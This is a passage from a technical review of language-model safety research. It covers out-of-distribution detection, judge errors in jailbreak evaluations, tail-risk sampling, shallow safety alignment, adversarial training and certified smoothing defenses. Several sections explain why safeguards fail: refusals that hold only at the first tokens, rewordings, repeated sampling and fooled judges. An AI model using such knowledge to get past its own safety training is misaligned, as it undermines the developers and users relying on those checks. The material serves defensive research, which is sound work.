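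| Score for the summary (AUROC) | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Relative distance | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

These figures depend on details of the setup. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison, the plain distance reached only 63% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. For translations of IT texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 34% in the 2022 experiment and 91% in theirs, which used a model trained for far fewer steps.

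Detectors for classifiers fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, but without classes they fit a single Gaussian to all embeddings. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that a text generator's embeddings can form several clusters. An input whose embedding falls in the empty space between clusters may then be close to the overall center, and the detector may wrongly treat it as familiar.

### Answering selectively

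The BBC summarizer may do well on some CNN articles, so declining every unfamiliar input could mean losing good summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore propose selective generation, where the system gives its output only if it predicts that the output is good. To test such predictions, they had people rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets.

Perplexity was somewhat useful for familiar articles. Its rank correlation with the ratings (Kendall's τ) was 0.256, which means it put about 63% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. For summaries of chats, τ fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs. The relative distance did better on all four datasets together, with a τ of 0.385, than on BBC articles alone, where τ was 0.053.

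The combined score adds a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, and the system withholds the summaries with the highest totals. Across all four datasets, this raised τ from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.415. The system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept those of BBC and CNN articles until it was withholding about 30% of all summaries. Unlike conformal abstention, the method does not guarantee an error rate.

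### Looking at tokens and layers

Averaging the embeddings of a text can erase what makes it unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance measure based on the averages can distinguish them.

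Their method, AP-OOD, uses attention pooling, a weighted average in which a token with embedding z gets a weight proportional to exp(β · wᵀz). The vector w comes from training. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, wᵀz is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted average of wᵀz is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, wᵀz is 0 for both tokens, and so is the average. The full method uses M such vectors and adds up the squared differences:

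d² = Σⱼ (average of wⱼᵀz in the text − average of wⱼᵀz in the training data)²

where both averages are weighted. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and with enough vectors the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Training makes d² small for familiar texts, and an extra term in the loss keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero.

With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD missed an average of 4.7% of the unfamiliar articles, stories and chats, while the best earlier method in the comparison missed 27.8%. In translation, AP-OOD missed an average of 70.4% of unfamiliar sentences, and the best earlier method missed 77.1%. Hofmann and colleagues caution that a method that works on a few datasets may not work on the many other possible unfamiliar inputs.

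Shaheen and Mendelson aim to keep Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, within a chosen scope without retraining it. They track how a text's representation changes from one layer of the network to the next, using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into features that people can often label, such as "financial reporting". For each layer, they average the features over all tokens, remove those common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest. From in-scope texts, they estimate p(j | i), the probability that feature j is active in a layer if feature i was active in the layer before. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of features, so rare transitions raise it.

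Shaheen and Mendelson compared the transitions with the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and an untuned copy of the model. When one category of news was in scope and three others were out of scope, the transitions gave AUROCs of 88% to 98% on the 2-billion-parameter model, and the ratio gave 73% to 82%. The ratio scored higher when the texts were of quite different kinds, with 99.8% against 91.7% for newsgroup posts and movie reviews. It also scored higher, 87% against 74%, on a dataset with 150 narrow kinds of request in scope. They think the transition features are too coarse for such fine distinctions.

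Some of the decisions counted as errors on news were reasonable. For example, the detector accepted a report on the quarterly loss of Gateway, a computer maker, as business news, but the dataset labels the report as science and technology.

### Inventing the missing class

A language model can write examples of unfamiliar text when a detector lacks them. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They put familiar examples in the prompt to get outliers close to the familiar data. For outliers from another domain, such as mathematics, they had the model write a few seed examples and then more like them. They then trained a smaller model to classify text with three labels, for instance "toxic", "not toxic" and "out-of-distribution".

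This classifier missed none of the mathematics and programming problems in the test when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar online comments. Detection based on the maximum softmax score of a classifier without the third label missed all of them. Unfamiliar texts were much harder to detect when they resembled the familiar ones. In two tests where the familiar data came from one category of harmful conversation and the unfamiliar data from others, the synthetic method missed 56% and 66% of the unfamiliar texts. Even a classifier trained on real examples of the unfamiliar categories missed 22% and 51%.

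This repair restores the fixed label set and adds one label for everything else. It assumes that the invented outliers resemble those that will appear in use.

### Can a detector be ready for anything?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study whether a detector can do without such guesses. It learns from familiar examples only and must later separate them from a distribution it has never seen. If a share α of later inputs is unfamiliar, its overall risk of error is

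R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is the chance of flagging a familiar input and R_out the chance of accepting an unfamiliar one.

No detector can be perfect if the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, without further assumptions, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even if the two distributions never overlap. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many familiar distributions, and an input that is familiar under one may be unfamiliar under another.

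A detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. It can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit into a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Certain smoothness conditions on the distributions can replace the requirement that familiar and unfamiliar inputs be separated by τ.

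The number of examples needed may be impractically large. Covering a square with sides of 10τ takes a few dozen circles of radius τ. Covering the corresponding cube in 512 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in Ren and colleagues' translation model, takes more than 10^512 balls of the same radius. Real embeddings occupy only a small part of that space, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than in the worst case. But a distance-based detector still depends on embeddings that separate the texts it is supposed to distinguish.

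### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a safety filter. It models safe requests and treats large deviations from them as potential threats. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from normal language to work. Ordinary filters instead learn from examples of harm, so attackers can look for kinds of harm that the examples don't cover.

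One system starts from about 40,000 safe prompts and represents each one with three embedding models. For each new prompt, it computes four numbers per embedding model from the nearest neighbors, such as whether the prompt falls into any safe prompt's neighborhood and how many of these neighborhoods contain it. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts converts the 12 numbers into a score. Two of the four numbers use neighborhoods among the prompts being tested, so a prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts the system tests with it.

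Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts in each test, then counted how many safe prompts their detector flagged. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the better of the detector's two versions flagged 2.0% of the safe prompts. The best competitor, a commercial filter called Perspective API, flagged 51.7%. However, the safe prompts came from a separate collection of instructions and questions, so a detector could do well by telling posts from instructions, without recognizing offensive content.

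The same doubt applies to the tests in other languages. The system learned only from English prompts, yet its AUROC for toxic texts in 14 languages was 95% or higher. If the safe prompts in these tests were also in English, as the general procedure suggests, a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also have scored well on the Japanese test.

When harmful requests look ordinary, the method is much weaker. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, it had to flag 78% to 88% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful texts, depending on the version. The range was 81% to 88% on XSTest, whose prompts test the line between safe and unsafe requests. Another test treated preferred replies as safe and rejected replies from the same dataset as harmful. The two often differed by only a phrase, and no method that Ganguly and colleagues tried did much better than chance. They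 note that even the preferred replies contained profanity, so the supposedly safe data included what the detector was meant to find.

An attack designed to make harmful requests look innocent was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 98%, though the system also flagged 4.4% of safe prompts. Disguising a harmful request can therefore leave traces in the embedding, but a plainly worded one may not need a disguise.

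Harmless requests can also look unfamiliar. OR-Bench collects safe prompts that filters tend to refuse, and the system flagged 22% to 25% of them. Most of the specialized filters flagged more, although one version of Llama Guard flagged only 15%.

When harmful prompts are rare, even a detector with low error rates may flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that the detector flags 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it flags 950 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using typicality as a quick first screen and leaving borderline cases to a method that can reason about intent.

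### When the answer becomes unfamiliar

An ordinary prompt can lead to an unusual text, because the model continues from its own output and may drift. A score computed from the prompt alone doesn't reflect this drift, since it stays the same however the answer develops. Shaheen and Mendelson's transitions don't track it either, because they run from layer to layer as the model processes a given text, not from token to token as it writes.

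Ren et al. and Hofmann et al. also score the output. In the 2022 experiments, scoring the output worked better than scoring the input for summaries, but worse for translations. Ren et al. suggest that bad summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the human-written summaries that define what is familiar. Both teams average or pool over a whole output, so their results concern finished texts.

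Ganguly and colleagues built their system into software that runs language models, where it checks the text every 20 tokens and can stop the model midway. This slowed generation by 1.5% with 500 prompts and by 6% with 5,000. These figures don't measure how well the system judges an unfinished answer. A provable bound on off-topic output requires a certificate, which such a check doesn't provide.

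Familiarity is also harder to define partway through an answer. The first 20 tokens of a harmless reply may look unlike any complete prompt, so a fair comparison would need safe answers cut off at the same point. Even then, a harmless story can move far from its opening, for example from a kitchen to a ship.

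## What counts as an adversarial failure when the output is free text?

A prompt from someone who wants a model to misbehave can look quite ordinary, so a test of familiarity may miss it. Research on adversarial robustness asks instead how badly an adversary can make the model fail. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for an input x as

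W(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

where C(x) contains the changed versions of x that the adversary may use, and d measures how much the output of the model f changes. For an image classifier, C(x) is usually a norm ball around one photograph, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

None of this applies cleanly to a language model. An adversary can write any prompt, so C(x) has no boundary. Two replies can mean the same thing but share almost no words, so d has no obvious definition and somebody has to judge what counts as a failure. The output f(x) is a probability distribution over texts, and each reply is only one sample from it.

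### Any prompt is allowed

Norm balls are useful in classification because the correct label depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it is not an attack, and a small ball rules out such swaps. But instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt, so there is no similar reason to exclude any prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from label invariance to output safety.

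Attacks on language models have no common measure of strength like the perturbation ball used for images. Two teams working on images could both allow changes of 8/255 per pixel and compare their results directly. With language models, one attack may test a single prompt while another collects thousands of replies. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing attacks at equal effort or equal success. The setups also need to match. When they ran one automated attack on one model, its success rate varied from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the chat format and numerical precision, even though all the choices were reasonable.

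Researchers testing language models also lose a check that works for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always replace it with another image, so if the attack still fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, while people working by hand succeed. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

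### The judge's mistakes

People disagree about what is harmful. For example, Beyer and colleagues mention test questions about drugs that are illegal in some countries but not in others. Some outcomes of an attack are easy to check, such as whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have, but researchers use another language model to judge most text.

Let t be the true share of harmful replies, f the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful replies that it misses. The test reports

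r = (1 − m) · t + f · (1 − t)

Suppose that the true failure rate t is 2%, the judge's false positive rate f is 5% and its miss rate m is 10%. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

If the judge flags a fraction f of harmless replies and misses a fraction m of harmful ones, we can calculate the true failure rate t from the reported rate r with t = (r − f)/(1 − f − m). When failures are rare, this correction needs an accurate value of f. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the judge flags 6% of this model's harmless replies. The test reports 7.7%, and a correction that assumes f is 5% gives 3.2%.

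A judge with the same error rates on every model ranks the models correctly as long as f + m is less than 1, because r then rises with t. The ranking can change if the error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model fails 4% of the time, but because of its writing style the judge flags only 1% of its harmless replies. Its reported rate is 4.6%, so it looks safer than the first model although it fails twice as often. A defense can cause the same distortion if it changes how a model writes.

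Beyer and colleagues looked for such effects in about 5.27 million replies, each scored by two commonly used judges. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. At least one judge's errors must therefore vary with the attack and the model, but this comparison can't identify which judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with people's. The researchers ran several kinds of attack on four open models, kept the replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. One judge's AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all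 of them gave the same wrong answer.

These judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of replies, because the selection left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had passed. The selection also provides no estimate of how many harmful replies the first judge missed. The human labels reflect a choice to count a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked.

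Wrong flags most inflate the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts and stop at the first flag. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, the chance of at least one flag in 100 harmless replies is 99.4%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on large numbers of samples had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for wrong flags.

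Defenses can benefit from a judge's errors too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a defense may get a near-perfect score if its output filter resembles the judge. The filter blocks what the judge would flag, and the judge overlooks whatever the filter lets through.

### One reply or ten thousand

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, so that each prompt has one reproducible reply. Chatbots usually sample their replies. If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, its greedy reply will most likely be a refusal, and the test will record no failure. But because sampled replies are drawn independently, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

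Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models, without any special wording to get around their safety training. They compared one greedy reply per question with 10,000 samples:

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
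| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model looks safer can depend on the number of samples per question. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per question, and less safe after that.

With so many samples, even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless replies would mark 63% of the questions as failures for a model that never fails. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT, the judge that had selected the replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If its wrong flags were equally common for all five models, they could account for at most 17.9% of the questions, the share marked as failures for Olmo-3-7B, and most of Llama's 74.0% would be real. But judges' error rates do vary between models.

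The first column describes a model's most likely reply, and the second describes what someone could get by asking 10,000 times. For most users, the relevant figure is the probability that a single reply is harmful. Even a tiny probability may matter if a model has millions of users.

Measuring a tiny probability directly takes a great many samples. If it is 0.0001, then 500 samples will most likely contain no harmful reply at all. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw k replies x from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference:

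estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, while p(x) and q(x) are the reply's probabilities under the real and the altered model. Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful replies. If their average weight is 0.0005, the estimate is 100 · 0.0005/500, or 0.0001. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimate.

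A risk estimate for one question may be a poor guide to the risk for another, even when only the wording differs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question in 25 ordinary ways, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

### Narrow the question or improve the test?

Rando, Schwinn, Beyer and their colleagues first circulated their papers in February and March 2025. All three groups conclude that progress in research on attacks and defenses for language models is hard to measure, but they rely on different evidence.

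Rando and colleagues show how definitions have become vaguer in six areas of research. In machine unlearning, for example, the goal used to be a model identical to one that had never seen a certain data point. Now researchers want models to forget whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, and nobody can say exactly which knowledge that includes. Schwinn and colleagues draw on the history of image classifiers, where later tests broke more than 50 published defenses. Beyer and colleagues measure the noise in the tests. Safety datasets typically have 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a defense that seems to lower the rate by a few points may have had no effect.

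The main disagreement is over the remedy. Rando and colleagues accept a vague definition of success when a paper demonstrates an immediate danger, but for scientific progress they want formal problems of limited scope. Schwinn and colleagues suggest, for example, a test that could count only slurs, which are easy to detect. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. An attack succeeds if the key appears, and everyone knows that a successful prompt exists. Schwinn and colleagues also call for open models and shared leaderboards.

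Beyer and colleagues keep the broad question and try to improve each step of the test. They ask for larger datasets, stated uncertainty, sampled replies and several judges, and they want people to check about 100 replies for every new attack or defense. Researchers testing a defense should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score as perfectly safe.

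The secret key restores a fixed set of two labels, which eliminates the judge's errors. But success on such a test may not carry over to real misuse. Schwinn and colleagues concede that classifiers that held up inside norm balls could still fail when an image's colors changed, and that people, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewordings defeated the safety training of many language models. The broader tests are closer to real use, but better statistics can't determine what counts as harm. Beyer and colleagues would limit the tests to content that nearly all developers prohibit.

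Free text also helps defenders, because separate classifiers can screen the meaning of prompts and replies. Schwinn and colleagues report strong results for such filters. However, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove two limits on filtering under cryptographic assumptions. For some specially constructed language models, no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and filtering outputs can be just as intractable.

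### Safety in the first few tokens

A model's own safety training can also be less thorough than a test of complete replies suggests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that they differed far more at the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied such an opening to the base model, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

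The chain rule shows why this may be a problem:

p(harmful reply) = p(its first token) · p(the rest | its first token)

Training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor to 0.0001 while leaving the second at 0.9. The model then looks safe in an ordinary test, but if a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, by chance or through an attack, the model will probably continue much as the base model would.

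Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by what a base model can already do. Once a reply starts with "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so training on it changes little. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is initially less than

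C · √(2ε)

The gradient measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the model's parameters, and C is an upper limit on that response for the logits. For ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.2C. Real text is less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities did rise after the opening in two Llama models, but they describe even a probability of 0.5 as high for open-ended text. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is no reduction, so the theorem explains the tendency only in an idealized case.

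Qi and colleagues' repair is to train on replies that start badly and then turn into a refusal. For a harmful request x with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the training minimizes

−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

where k is 0 half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. Like training on the beginnings of failed reasoning attempts, this adds prefixes that ordinary training leaves out. When a reply had already gone wrong for 5 to 40 tokens, the original model produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases and the repaired one in 3% to 5%. The cost in usefulness was small: in comparisons with a reference model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. An automated attack on the prompt still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases, and further training on harmful examples could still undo the safety training.

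The repair assumes that replies go wrong early. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal, and they propose training models to recover at any point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages extended the effect further into the reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training.

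*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as the norm, but it has the model assess the request before replying. The effect of training then extends over the whole assessment and is strongest near the decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, so their safety still depends heavily on that one point in the text.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst change within each image's norm ball. A direct equivalent for language models would search for the prompts most likely to produce harmful replies and train the model to refuse them. This is slow, because prompts consist of separate tokens and can't change in small steps. Many recent methods therefore change the tokens' embeddings instead. In the form given by Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context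 Learning Theory*, training minimizes

−a · E[ log( p(safe reply | e + δ) / p(harmful reply | e + δ) ) ] − E[ log p(answer | ordinary prompt) ]

The vector e denotes the embeddings of a harmful prompt, and δ is the change to them that makes the harmful reply most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The second term keeps the model useful for ordinary requests, and the parameter a sets the balance between the two terms.

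This brings back a norm ball, but the ball no longer represents the inputs that look the same to a person. Most points in it don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why the training should help against real prompts. Fu and Wang give the first theoretical explanation. For a simplified model that solves regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that shrinks as the radius ε used in training grows. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limit only the number of search steps, so that they have fewer settings to tune. The radius is thus a training setting, and a user can't infer from it which prompts the model can withstand.

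Adversarial training often helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found improvements against several families of attack, with some loss of effectiveness. But the protection doesn't always extend to other attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe a model that was trained against one kind of attack and resisted others with the same objective, but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently.

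Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has concentrated on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected whether those prompts represent what people write. This would explain why trained models still fail on simple rewordings. Their remedy is to have a second language model generate more varied prompts for the training. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average (in total variation, a distance between 0 and 1), the average worst-case loss on real prompts differs from the one in training by at most

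2Mε

With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. But nobody can measure ε because the true distribution of prompts is unknown, and an adversary doesn't draw prompts from it anyway. Their models were considerably more robust than earlier ones in tests that again used StrongREJECT as the judge.

Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, put a ball around the training data as a whole. They train the model against the worst reweighting of the examples within a given divergence, which gives harder examples more influence. They report much lower attack success while maintaining usefulness. The guarantee covers only reweightings of the training set, so it doesn't extend to kinds of prompts missing from that set.

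Stronger tests can give very different results. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three models with full knowledge of their defenses, most of which were filters or added instructions. The models refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests with defenses that involve no randomness, but 62% to 88% with defenses that randomly alter the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't take the higher rates as proof of robustness, because the randomness may only have kept the attack from finding prompts that would have worked.

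## Can a robustness certificate cover a free-text answer?

A certificate would show whether random changes to a prompt remove a model's weak points or only hide them, because it also covers untried attacks. For image classifiers, randomized smoothing provides certificates by classifying many noisy copies of an image and counting how often each label appears.

A certificate requires one answer to win more than half of the votes, which is hard if every wording counts as a different answer. Suppose that each noisy copy has a 99% probability of matching the most common answer at each token. Only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the copies then match it over a whole text of 100 tokens, so there is no certificate.

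Prompts cause a second problem because they are made of discrete tokens, which Gaussian noise can't shift by small amounts. Noise can turn a pixel value of 120 into 123.4, which is still a shade of gray, but there is no token a third of the way between "cat" and "carpet". Smoothing a language model therefore requires a way to sort the outputs into classes and, if the attacker can change the prompt, a different kind of noise.

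### Voting on verdicts

Seferis and colleagues solve the first problem by having a second language model sort the replies before the vote. This model can label each reply as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's commands, or group it with replies that have the same meaning. They apply this method to vision-language models, which read an image along with a text prompt, and add noise only to the image.

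The vote now counts a judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. Let p be the share of noisy copies that truly lead to a harmless reply, q the share that the judge labels harmless, and e the judge's error rate. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones at the same rate as the reverse, then q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. The correction raises the share because most replies are harmless, so most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms. With noise of σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.64 to 0.80. Seferis and colleagues also prove that one can use q in place of p without knowing e, as long as q is above one half and e is below it.

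Both results depend on the two kinds of error being equally common. Suppose instead that the judge never flags a harmless reply but passes 5% of the harmful ones. Then q = p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. The true share is now lower than q, and the radius should be 0.63. A worse judge can reverse the conclusion. If it passes 40% of harmful replies and flags no harmless ones, q = 0.60 means p is about 0.33, so the vote certifies the input as harmless even though two thirds of the replies are harmful.

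When the judge's false positive rate f and miss rate m differ, the correction for reported failure rates applies here too. In terms of harmless replies, it is

p = (q − m) / (1 − f − m)

Someone who knows only upper limits for f and m should assume that f is zero and m is at its limit, since this gives the lowest p. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows how to get such a limit for a judge that screens inputs, by counting how many labeled malicious examples it lets through. If the judge misses none of 300 independent examples, its true miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If a developer used the same examples to choose among 20 versions of the judge's instructions, the union bound raises the limit to about 2%.

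A limit of this kind holds for attacks like the ones in the test. In use, the system votes on noisy copies of the image it receives, and an attacker may already have altered that image. The limit also has to hold for replies to the altered image, so a low miss rate on ordinary replies isn't enough.

Even with a perfect judge, the certificate applies to the majority of replies, not to each one. At the edge of the certified radius, it guarantees only that about half of the replies are harmless, so a system that shows the user one at random could still do harm almost half the time.

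Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using a set of harmful requests, with Gemma 2 as the judge. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the average radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Using 100 copies gave about half that radius and took 2.8 seconds on four GPUs, while 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. One request shown in detail got no certificate because most of the model's replies to it were harmful.

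### Noise made of words

This certificate does not cover attacks that reword the prompt. To cover changes to text, researchers replace Gaussian noise with random masking, substitution or deletion.

Masking hides a random selection of words. Suppose a classifier sees only s of a text's n words, and an attacker has replaced d of the n. The probability that none of the replaced words is visible is

ρ = C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

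where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In those cases, the classifier reads exactly what it would have read without the attack, and its verdict is the same. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − ρ. If the classifier sees 10 of 100 words and the attacker replaces three, ρ is 0.727. A label that had 90% of the vote keeps at least 63%, so it still wins.

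If masking leaves s of n words visible and the attacker replaces one word, the chance ρ that the replaced word is hidden is 1 − s/n. The classifier might give any answer when the new word is visible, so even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive only if ρ is above one half. Masking must therefore hide more than half of the words to certify even one replacement.

The certified distance here is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. One inserted word shifts everything after it, so a small insertion can count as a large change. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. It deletes each token with some probability and joins the remaining tokens.

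Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the attacker inserts one token. In 90% of the copies, the inserted token is deleted, and what remains is distributed like a copy of the original. A label that had 90% of the vote therefore keeps at least 81% (0.9 · 0.9). After five insertions it has at least 53%, still a majority, so the certificate covers five insertions.

Long texts usually stay recognizable when a larger share of their tokens is deleted, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. Across four classification tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, this increased the average certified distance by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate, because an attacker who lengthens the text also changes the deletion rate.

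A model may struggle with a text that has many words missing. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps with synonyms and drop the copies of the text whose meaning differs from the rest. They report average radii of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for grade-school mathematics. All three tasks have fixed answers, and the radius applies to the text only after a language model has cut it down to its most important words.

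The synonyms also weaken the proof. Masking works because it removes all information about the hidden word, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. The certificate also includes a factor for how often the prediction changes when a replaced word is visible. Wang and colleagues don't know this factor's worst value under attack, so they estimate it from the unattacked text. Their estimate assumes that the prediction is roughly independent of whether a replaced word is visible, but an attacker would choose words for which this is false.

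All these distances are proxies for differences in meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

### What recent defenses prove

Several defenses from 2026 use smoothing against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, make N copies of a prompt, randomly disrupt characters or words in each, and repair the result with steps such as spell-checking or paraphrasing. The model answers every copy, a judge sorts the replies into refusals and acceptances, and the majority decides. Let α be the probability that one copy of an attacked prompt leads to a refusal. They prove that the vote refuses with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

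α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For 100 copies and ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.62. The theorem describes how voting strengthens a defense that already works more than half the time. If an attack leaves α at 0.4, a vote among 100 copies leads to refusal only about 3% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy. To calculate how much disruption is enough, Lin and colleagues assume that α grows at least in proportion to the disruption, but nobody knows the rate for a new attack. When the majority favors answering, the system writes a new reply to the original question, which was not part of the vote.

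*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states a threat model in which the attacker may replace up to R tokens of the user's text but can't change the surrounding template. The system masks tokens at random, and a model with extra training on masked prompts votes to refuse or comply. In the paper's tests, the defense reduced one automated attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

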